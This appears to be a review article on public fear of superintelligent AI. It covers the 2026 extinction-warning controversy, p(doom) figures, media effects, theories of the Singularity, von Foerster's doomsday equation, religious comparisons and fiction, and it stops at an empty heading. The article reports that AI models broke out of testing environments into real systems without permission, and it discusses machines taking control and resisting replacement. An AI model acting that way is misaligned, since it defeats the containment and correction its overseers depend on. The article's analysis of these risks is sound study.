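# Public Fear of Superintelligent AI: The Singularity Story, the Media and the Charge of Distraction

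## Background: the warnings, the people who give them and the people who object

Public fear of superintelligent AI is the fear that companies will build machines far more capable than people, and that those machines will kill everyone or permanently take control from humans. For decades, mostly novelists, film-makers and a few specialists talked about this. In September 2026 it became front-page news. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at two leading AI companies, OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on the social platform X that both were "gambling with our lives". Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that the post drew over 110 million views within days.

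Critics objected almost as quickly. On 14 September, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with damage AI already does. The same day, Ball (2026) made a similar complaint in the title of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. The two sides disagree about what the public should pay attention to, as well as about what AI will do, and researchers can study the first disagreement without settling the second.

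### Four terms

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A program that proved theorems better than every mathematician but could do nothing else would not count either.

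Campaigners now often use a lower bar. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. This definition drops "much smarter" and replaces "practically every field" with "most cognitive tasks". A company could build AI that meets it well before building AI that meets the earlier one, so two people who disagree about how near superintelligence is may simply be using different definitions. For now the only examples are descriptions of future systems. Coxon described "superhuman systems that can hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight", as quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

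Existential risk is a wider idea than risk of extinction. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life "or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years as endurable, though horrible, because humanity could recover. A worldwide totalitarian state that never ended would be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived, and the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry gives that example. This distinction is easy to miss. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, wrote in September 2026 that he expected humans to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without better methods, and that "most people could die" as a result. The permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe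 even if some people survived.

An extinction warning is a public statement that advanced AI may kill everyone or take lasting control from humans. The best-known is a single sentence from 2023, in which hundreds of researchers, investors and academics, along with the heads of the major AI companies, declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence includes no probability, date or mechanism, which is probably part of why so many people could sign it.

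Present harms are the damage AI does now, such as racist chatbot output, discrimination, fraud, job loss, surveillance, pollution and harm to children. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, wrote a paper warning that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, tended to promote racism, were very expensive and did heavy damage to the environment. Google fired her for it in 2020, according to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026).

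### Who is arguing

The researchers who fear loss of control want the public to think about AI systems that nobody has built yet and that nobody knows how to control. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, is the most famous of them. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend), backed Coxon and wrote that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Many in this group want a slowdown or a ban. Signatories of a Future of Life Institute statement asked for a prohibition until the public wants superintelligence and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates the statement to October 2025. Opponents like to mock these people for predicting doom next year,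 but the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell protested in an interview for Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that the case "isn't about imminence".

Researchers and campaigners who work on present harms want attention on the products people already live with and the firms that sell them. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru accuses tech leaders of "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She also thinks they lobby for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. Lennard would direct public attention to data centres and AI in war.

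AI companies emphasize both the benefits of AI and their own caution. In response to the September row, an Anthropic spokesperson told CNBC that the company had always been open about "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" and was building some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, The Next Web reported in *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Within the week, two chief executives went further. OpenAI's Sam Altman cited safety concerns as a reason for not listing the company on the stock market in 2026, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for "pacing at the frontier", according to Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*.

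Sceptics of AI's power doubt that machines have, or will soon have, the abilities they would need for the warnings to come true. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026) accepts that people inside the labs believe what they say, and presumes that superintelligence will come eventually. He objects that no one has explained in any serious detail how a machine with a motive and a great deal of intelligence would kill every human being. He would rather people worried about cyberattacks, disinformation and the concentration of power in a few companies. Ball argues instead that working in the industry makes someone a less reliable commentator on AI, and that most of the industry's predictions have been wrong.

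Arguments based on the weakness of current AI should be read with their date in mind. Obsolete reported that OpenAI's GPT-5, which disappointed many users in August 2025, had put people who fear losing control of AI on the defensive. About a year later, Axios described "breathtaking leaps" in what AI systems could do on their own.

Right-wing critics of regulation want the public to consider its drawbacks. Two of the Trump administration's AI advisers took the disappointment over GPT-5 as vindication. David Sacks declared, "The Doomer narratives were wrong," and Sriram Krishnan called the notion of imminent human-level AI "a distraction". Gebru's allies use the same word, but they want the companies reined in. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the September alarm as a "doom loop" and put his trust in the free market, industry collaboration and engagement with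 government. But the right is split. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed the call for a prohibition.

Many people belong to two groups at once. Hubinger works for an AI company and fears loss of control, and many of his colleagues in the industry apparently do too. By The Next Web's count, roughly 1,400 employees of the leading companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government for tools to pace automated AI development. Marcus is sceptical about extinction and spends much of his time on present harms. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt signed the prohibition statement while complaining about a present harm, products that "groom our kids".

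"Doomer" is the name that opponents give to people who fear loss of control. Journalists have adopted it as shorthand, but many of those it describes would rather call themselves advocates for AI safety, as Obsolete notes in an article with the word in its headline. It is also a poor label because it covers both people who think humanity is almost certainly finished and people who put the chance of extinction at 10%, and so think survival is nine times as likely.

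### P(doom)

Figures like that 10% are called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines it as the subjective probability that AI will cause an existentially catastrophic outcome. "Subjective" means that the number reflects how strongly one person expects that outcome. An airline's accident rate comes from counting flights and crashes, so anyone who repeats the count should get the same answer. There are no past cases of superintelligence to count, and there is no standard method for working out p(doom). Each person considers how fast AI will improve, how hard it is to control and how well governments will cope, and then picks a number.

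Researchers' estimates of the existential risk from AI vary widely. Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99% and Yann LeCun at effectively zero, as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports. The survey in that paper found that the experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least worried. This could mean that learning about the subject makes people worry, or that worried people read about it; a single survey cannot show which. Sources also differ on what one person's estimate is. Axios gives Hinton's as 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives it as 50%.

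Often the figures do not even concern the same event. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collected two of the higher estimates, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the result of a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. Next to two from Axios, they look like this:

| Who | Figure | Chance of what | By when, or on what condition | Source |
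| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | human extinction | within the next decade | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | things going "really, really badly" | no date | Axios |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | human extinction | no date | Klainerman |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (reportedly) | 70% | human extinction | within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Klainerman |
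| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | median 5% | extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | no date | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |

Amodei's figure appears in lists of extinction estimates, but he was not talking specifically about extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes another version, in which he gave a 10–25% chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Williams's 70% depends on a major condition, and without it his number might be far lower. The survey's mean was 16.2%, more than three times its median, because at least half of the researchers answered 5% or less while a minority gave much higher numbers. A journalist can therefore truthfully report either the mean or the median, depending on the story.

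Two people with the same p(doom) may expect different things. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the figure into four component probabilities and notes that different combinations can add up to the same total but imply quite different outcomes for growth and welfare. According to the paper, there were no known expert estimates of the components.

A survey with more respondents still records beliefs rather than measuring the risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the 2023 survey question. The models learned from text in which people had already argued about the number, so their answers are hardly an independent check.

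None of this shows that the danger is small, since a risk that cannot be measured may still be high, and a belief about it can be well or badly argued. But these estimates can mislead when they reach the public. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. A Boeing engineer would base such a figure on test flights, whereas an AI researcher may be using 10% as shorthand for "enormous uncertainty". Most of the public will assume that the researcher's figure rests on the same kind of evidence as the engineer's.

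### What news does, and what researchers can count

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people think are important. If every bulletin leads with AI for a week, the theory predicts that more viewers will rank AI among the big problems of the day, including some who may think the bulletins are nonsense. It does not predict what they will conclude about AI.

Framing influences the conclusions readers draw by selecting some aspects of an issue so that a particular reading of it seems natural. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems without permission. One reporter could describe this as machines escaping human control and quote Hinton. Another could describe it as two companies failing to secure a dangerous product and quote a liability lawyer. Both stories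 would be accurate, but the first would lead readers to think about extinction and the second about present harms.

Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind unprompted. Pollsters can measure it with an open question, such as "What worries you about AI?" If they ask "Are you worried that AI could end humanity?", they are measuring agreement, and people may agree even if they had never thought about the issue before being asked.

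To find out whether any of this is happening, researchers measure the volume of coverage, its content, its reach on social media, and public opinion. Volume is the easiest to measure, since researchers only have to count the articles that mention AI and extinction in a given month. But the count includes both warnings and rebuttals, so Coxon's television interview with Anderson Cooper and Marcus's reply to it each add one.

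Content studies avoid this problem by having people or software sort articles by theme or frame. The sorting takes judgement. Lennard's column, for example, starts with the executives' warnings and then turns to data centres, so a coder has to decide whether it is about extinction or present harms. Even good coding can only describe what newsrooms published, not what readers took away.

Journalists constantly misread reach, though it looks like the most reliable of these measures. X counts two views when someone sees a post on a computer and again on a phone, and it counts authors' views of their own posts (*About view counts*). So Huamani treated views as people when she wrote for the Associated Press that Coxon's posts had reached "more than 100 million people overnight", and the number of people on X who saw them is almost certainly smaller. Campaigners can also buy reach. The Philadelphia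 Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI, a British campaign group that warns about superintelligence, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with an established YouTube creator got 1.6 million. These counts don't measure whether anybody believed the videos.

Opinion surveys ask about belief, but their results depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard put a version of the 2023 researchers' question to their audience beforehand, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band, against 5% among the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives two likely causes of the gap: the wording had changed, and people who choose to attend such an event are presumably worried already. Campaigners' polls also need careful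 reading. The Future of Life Institute found that 5% of Americans supported the unregulated status quo, and its president, Max Tegmark, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% from 100%, in which case the 95% includes everyone who had no opinion. A single poll also cannot show what caused the opinions it records. To find out whether a news story changed people's opinions, a pollster has to ask the same question before and after it, preferably including some people who missed the story.

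How a belief spreads does not settle whether it is true. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, argues that when people repeat a claim because others are repeating it, a true warning can spread as well as a false one, so Coxon's 100 million views are no reason to believe him over researchers who said similar things to a much smaller audience. Likewise, if it turned out that people got their fear of AI from films, or from companies with shares to sell, that would explain the fear but would not change the size of the danger.

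## The Singularity: three meanings and the comparison with religion

Most extinction warnings assume that AI will improve well beyond human ability, perhaps very fast. People made that argument decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The expected event is popularly called the Singularity, a predicted point at which machines improve so fast that people can no longer foresee or control how human affairs change. But the word covers at least three different claims, and critics who call the idea a religion rarely say which one they mean.

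### From Good to Kurzweil

In 1951 the British computing pioneer Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes this and dates the next step to 1959, when the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one.

Good's best-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". People who quote that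 line often omit his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good thought the machine would probably arrive before 2000, and in 1965 he wrote that human survival depended on building it early. According to the writer James Barrat, Good noted in 1998 that he now suspected the word "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made "the Singularity" the usual name. He credited the word to the mathematician John von Neumann, who had used it in the 1950s for ordinary technical progress that kept accelerating. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essential feature. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based the dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but he also considered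 routes to superhuman intelligence other than AI. Computer networks might "wake up", people might merge with their computers, or biologists might improve the brain. He thought a ban would fail because every advance in automation gives such an advantage that somebody else would go ahead. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) later listed the Singularity as one of several scenarios.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a much larger audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He set the date at 2045, according to the forum LessWrong. The economist John Quiggin reviewed the book when it came out and republished the review in October 2026. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) describes two parts to Kurzweil's argument. The first rests on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years. Kurzweil expected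 the doubling to continue until computers equalled and then far outstripped human reasoning. The second is about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he expected to deliver immortality, first through tiny robots in the bloodstream and later by uploading minds into computers.

Quiggin objected that progress outside computing had become very slow. His copy of the book took six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as a steamship would have taken to bring it to his great-grandfather. His doubts about nanotechnology still look justified. His new subtitle, which puts superhuman AI twenty years away "like fusion power", is harder to reconcile with what AI systems were doing by 2026.

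### Three claims under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone, complained that people were mashing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". *Three Major Singularity Schools* (Yudkowsky, 2007) separates them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

| Meaning | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
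| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the past did | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict when AI will arrive | Kurzweil |
| Event horizon | Minds better than ours will make the future far stranger than gadgets would | Nobody can predict anything about what comes after | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement, and ability surges until it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

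The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's law to 2099 to predict how powerful computers will be. If the event horizon is real, nobody can know that, because smarter minds will have been making the decisions for decades. If there is an intelligence explosion, the forecast is far too low, because machines will be doing the research at machine speed. The event horizon and the intelligence explosion also conflict with each other, because someone who believes that the future after superintelligence is absolutely unpredictable can't also predict that intelligence will surge to the limits of physics.

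The strong form of the horizon claim is probably false. Yudkowsky illustrates the claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue. But a beginner could predict that Deep Blue would beat another beginner. Extinction warnings are predictions of that kind. The people who give them usually admit they don't know what a superintelligence would do, but they predict that humans would lose.

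So a warning can't rest on the strong horizon claim, which would make rescue as likely a guess as ruin. It doesn't strictly require an intelligence explosion either, since machines that passed human ability over thirty years could still end up in control. It does require a reason to think the machines' aims would conflict with ours, and none of the three meanings provides one.

### Growth that reaches infinity

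In mathematics a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or stops being defined. Many people assume that exponential growth gets there eventually, but it never does. A quantity x grows exponentially when its rate of growth is proportional to its size:

dx/dt = kx, which gives x = x₀·e^(kt)

Here x₀ is the starting value and k sets the growth rate. However large t becomes, x stays finite and always takes the same time to double.

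Now let the growth rate itself rise in proportion to x, so that a quantity twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms:

dx/dt = kx², which gives x = x₀/(1 − k·x₀·t)

This is hyperbolic growth. The bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero at t = 1/(k·x₀), and at that moment x is infinite.

If x₀ = 1 and k = 0.02, with time in years, both quantities start out growing at 2% a year and stay nearly equal for the first few years.

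| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Hyperbolic growth rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2% a year |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2 | 4% |
| 37.5 | 2.12 | 4 | 8% |
| 43.75 | 2.40 | 8 | 16% |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50 | 100% |
| 50 | 2.72 | infinite | infinite |

The hyperbolic quantity doubles in 25 years, then in 12.5, then in 6.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. No physical quantity can do this, so a hyperbola that fits real data must stop fitting before the date when it would become infinite. Forecasters can use that date as the latest point at which the model must fail, but they can't use it to predict what will happen instead.

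### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, fitted such a curve to world population. Most models of the time assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. They argued that humans are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can be better at keeping itself alive. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population, and worked out how strongly it did so from 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958.

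The answer was almost exactly dx/dt = kx². The estimates lay within about 7% of the curve on average, and the curve went to infinity in mid-November 2026 (2026.87). In their *Science* paper, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", they wrote that people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

The exact date was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster's paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

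The forecast did well for a long time. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) reports that conventional demographers repeatedly underestimated the population in the 1960s and 1970s, while the hyperbola stayed close to the actual figure. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The fitted formula gives about 3.5 billion people for 1974, when the real total reached 4 billion, but roughly 40 billion for 2022, when the real total reached 8 billion.

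The doubling times in *News just in* (Hart, 2026) show the failure most clearly. The world's population took 121 years to go from 1 to 2 billion and only 48 years to go from 2 to 4 billion. On a hyperbola, the next doubling should have taken about 24 years, half as long as the one before, but it took another 48. Growth had slowed from hyperbolic to exponential, and it has since slowed further. Women now have 2.2 children on average, compared with five in 1960.

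When the forecast began to fail depends on the measure used. TechSpot says that the curve tracked the population closely until the late 1970s, while the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it stayed accurate until about 1993. But the forecast depended on a larger population growing faster, and that link had already begun to weaken in the mid-1960s. A comparison of the totals alone would not have revealed the problem for a decade or more.

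The data had never determined the date very precisely either. *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a similar curve with doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well.

Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, which ended by proposing to halve the birth rate and aim for families of just over two children. Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) that von Foerster meant it partly as a joke about the hopelessness of assuming that nothing will change, and partly as a call to act on population. The world then did more or less what he recommended, though presumably not because of the paper.

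TechSpot rightly concludes that an AI model of growth can fit an accelerating trend for years without showing that the trend will last. But this doesn't mean that AI progress will slow as population growth did. Alexander (2019) suggests a reason in *1960*. In his reading of the population model, more people meant more inventors, and more inventions supported more people. This loop broke when richer people stopped having larger families. AI might restore it, because a company that earns more can buy more machines to do research.

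In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) makes a similar point as a critic, arguing that forecasts of runaway AI are "design documents" because companies with trillions of dollars are trying to make them come true. By contrast, nobody was spending trillions to keep the birth rate up. If Recht is right, though, the forecasts deserve more attention, because a plan with that much money behind it is more likely to come true than an extrapolated trend.

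Some people still fit hyperbolas to data to predict the date of the Singularity. Pedersen, in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, fitted them to five measures of AI progress and found that only the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour curved towards infinity. He took this to mean that excitement about AI was accelerating but AI progress was not. But two of his other measures, test scores and the share of code that AI writes, can't go above 100%, so they couldn't have curved towards infinity however fast AI improved.

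### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

An intelligence explosion doesn't need to reach infinity, or to follow any particular curve. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the most careful version in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He wrote AI for human-level machine intelligence, AI+ for anything above the human level, and AI++ for superintelligence, which he imagined as being at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

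1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning unless something prevents it. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. His conclusion is therefore much weaker than the popular picture in which everything changes within hours.

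Chalmers argued that people will eventually create human-level AI because the brain is a machine they will be able to emulate, and a good enough emulation would be as intelligent as the original. He added that unguided evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers should be able to produce it too. The main objection is that the mind does something no computer can do. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks human mathematical insight goes beyond any computation, and the philosopher John Searle argued that a program can manipulate symbols without understanding them. Searle's objection does little to weaken Chalmers's argument, which requires only that machines behave intelligently, for example by designing better machines, whether or not they understand what they are doing.

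The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people get to AI. Chalmers assumed that they would use an extendible method, one they could push further to get a better result. Ordinary programming and machine learning are both extendible. The objection is that some methods aren't, such as human reproduction, which produces human-level intelligence but can't be pushed further to produce superhuman intelligence. An exact copy of a brain might have the same problem, although engineers could run it faster. Vinge doubted that speed alone would achieve much, since a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight.

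The step from AI+ to superintelligence is the most doubtful, because it requires improvements to keep producing further improvements of similar size. The usual objection is diminishing returns. Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, where the outcome depends on how many further improvements each one triggers on average. If the average is 0.9, a single improvement leads to ten in all before the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the process continues until something physical stops it. Nobody knows whether the average is above or below 1, and in a later paper Yudkowsky himself described the economics of an intelligence explosion as "an open problem".

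The number may also differ between parts of the process. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates improvements in software, chip design and chip production. New software needs only a training run, but making more chips requires new factories, so an explosion might happen quickly in software and then have to wait for the factories to be built.

Chalmers listed defeaters that could prevent a singularity: disasters, a lack of desire to continue, and deliberate prevention. He thought the main obstacles would concern motivation rather than capacity. Good (1962) had already observed that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better one to replace it. Campaigners for a prohibition on superintelligence are asking for deliberate prevention, so they can accept every premise of the argument.

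### The comparison with religion

When von Foerster published his doomsday prediction, Time wrote that he had made it not "as a mystic does" but "with earnest and scholarly equations". Critics of the Singularity doubt that this difference matters much. Recht calls people in the San Francisco Bay Area who warn of AI doom a "millenarian death cult", a group that expects the present world to end soon and completely, and says that computers merely give them "illusory objectivity". Others call the Singularity "the rapture of the nerds", after the belief of some evangelical Christians that Christ will soon carry the faithful up to heaven. People usually trace the joke to a 1998 novel by Ken MacLeod.

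Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed the comparison in detail in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), which compares popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts. He found that both groups of writers were at odds with the world, expected a perfect one to replace it soon, and believed that people would need new bodies to live there. For Kurzweil and Moravec, the new body would be a computer running an uploaded mind.

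These features are easy to find in the texts. Vinge expected the human era to end within about thirty years. He wrote of "benevolent gods" and of immortality, and he closed with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that "God is what mind becomes" once it has passed beyond our comprehension. There is also a chosen few, since Kurzweil holds that people who live long enough to reach the Singularity need never die. He was taking a vast range of pills every day, which he credited with holding his biological age at 40. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres include the hope of escaping death in a bundle of ideologies they call TESCREAL.

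The comparison with religion fits hopes for the Singularity better than fears of it. In a religious apocalypse, God judges people, punishing the wicked and rescuing the faithful. In the extinction story, the machine kills everyone, including those who predicted it, and has no moral purpose in doing so. Believers in the rapture look forward to it, while people who warn of extinction mostly want to prevent it, and many would be glad to be wrong.

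Other contrasts between the AI warnings and religious prophecy are less clear. Prophets appeal to revelation, but some also offer arguments that outsiders can check, as the AI warnings do. William Miller, the American preacher who expected Christ's return in about 1843, did arithmetic that anybody could check, with numbers from the Book of Daniel. Religion also has conditional warnings. Jonah told Nineveh that it had forty days, the city repented, and God spared it. A better test is whether a forecaster describes in advance what would show the forecast to be wrong. Vinge did this when he wrote that if he was mistaken, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers couldn't automate the work of designing ever more complex chips.

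Even a perfect resemblance to religion wouldn't show that the warnings are false. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council finds ancient themes of the end times in talk of AI doom and concludes that policymakers can give the warnings less weight, since their main interest lies in the old anxieties they reveal. The same reasoning would have justified dismissing warnings about nuclear weapons. Fire from the sky, the destruction of cities and a poisoned earth are all very old religious images, and by the 1960s two governments could cause all three within an hour. Judging whether AI is dangerous requires examining AI itself. Yudkowsky makes the related complaint that people who call the Singularity "geek religion" have usually taken in none of the three claims.

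The critics' better argument is that people have predicted the end of the world many times and it has never come. Hart ends her account of the 1960 paper by assuring readers that another apocalypse will be along soon. This record is a fair reason to start out sceptical, but a weaker one than it seems. Nobody would be left to look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, so the record would contain only failures even if the danger had often been real. Failed predictions of smaller disasters, such as the famines Paul Ehrlich expected in the 1970s, are more informative, because people would have been around to notice if they had come true.

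The comparison with religion can explain how people talk and what they remember. The anthropologist Beth Singler has collected posts by people who called themselves "blessed by the algorithm", often because a website had shown them something they liked or had shown their work to others. People can talk this way without believing in superintelligence, so a journalist who writes about a "machine god" can expect readers to get the idea at once. This familiarity can also make people dismiss a claim before they have examined it. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* introduces Yudkowsky's beliefs as preposterous, alongside a geneticist's belief in the resurrection, before explaining what he believes.

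A fixed date probably helps most. MacEachern thinks the 1960 paper stayed famous because its theatrical details "pulled the analysis along". In October 2026, DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, used the year's "hyperbolic anxieties" about AI to introduce the paper to a new audience. The headlines still gave the exact date, which is von Foerster's birthday, and left out the margin of error.

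## What fiction contributes to the fear of machines

Audiences were watching machines destroy humanity long before Good published his argument about an intelligence explosion. The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek in which manufactured workers rebel and kill almost everyone. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government puts a computer in charge of its nuclear missiles to prevent war, and the computer uses them to take over the world. In *The Terminator* (1984), a defence network called Skynet starts a nuclear war and builds robots to hunt the survivors. Films about rogue machines are now more popular than ever, according to Marketplace's *Why AI is Hollywood’s favorite monster* (2024), which mentions the 2022 thriller *M3GAN*.

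These stories differ from the warnings. Čapek's robots have a grievance, and *Enslaved Minds*, a paper on AI and slavery, uses the play to ask whether intelligent machines might be justified in rebelling. A superintelligence, though, could be dangerous without resenting anybody. Armstrong (2014), in *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines*, complained that the Terminator is strong, armoured and implacable but lacks extreme intelligence, the one thing people should worry about. *Colossus* is probably the closest to the modern warnings, because its computer pursues the aim its makers gave it.

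Hollywood can't be the only source of the fear. In Turing's day, decades before *The Terminator*, a newspaper article portrayed humans as extinct "victims of their own brain products", according to Oxford University Press (2018). Films could still make the fear more common or more vivid, and researchers have studied whether they do.

### Four hopes and four fears

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) sorts the ideas in 300 fiction and nonfiction works into four hopes and four matching fears. People hope that AI will let them live much longer, but fear that someone who keeps upgrading their body may end up more machine than human. They hope for a life without work, but fear that nobody will need them. They hope for machines that satisfy every desire, but fear that people will then lose interest in one another. They hope that AI will give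 them power over their enemies, but fear that it will turn on them.

Control links the hope and the fear in each pair. A weapon clever enough to defeat any enemy is frightening if its owner can't control it, so a company or government that promises such a weapon also reminds people of the danger.

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal then tested all eight ideas on a representative sample of 1,078 people in the UK. The table gives the percentages of respondents who had heard each idea, felt strongly excited or concerned about it, and thought it likely to come true.

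| Idea | What AI might do | Heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immortality | let people live forever | 19 | 25 | 21 | 19 |
| Inhumanity | make people more machine than human | 13 | 8 | 38 | 12 |
| Ease | make daily life easier | 53 | 29 | 13 | 48 |
| Obsolescence | replace people in jobs and relationships | 55 | 8 | 51 | 35 |
| Gratification | become the perfect friend | 16 | 11 | 30 | 18 |
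| Alienation | make people prefer AI to human company | 20 | 8 | 51 | 18 |
| Dominance | strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30 | 17 | 34 | 42 |
| Uprising | let computers become more powerful than people | 44 | 7 | 45 | 30 |

People were more worried than excited about six of the eight scenarios, including two that Cave and Dihal had classed as hopes. The uprising figures are easy to over-read, because the statement described computers becoming more powerful than us but did not mention them killing anyone. The survey also predates the widespread use of ChatGPT by several years, so it is better treated as a record of past opinion than as a guide to opinion now.

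The survey by Cave and colleagues provides little evidence that films caused people's worry about AI. Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. Six of those named the film *A.I.* and two named *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues said that 14 answers were too few to support any conclusion.

### Studies of viewers

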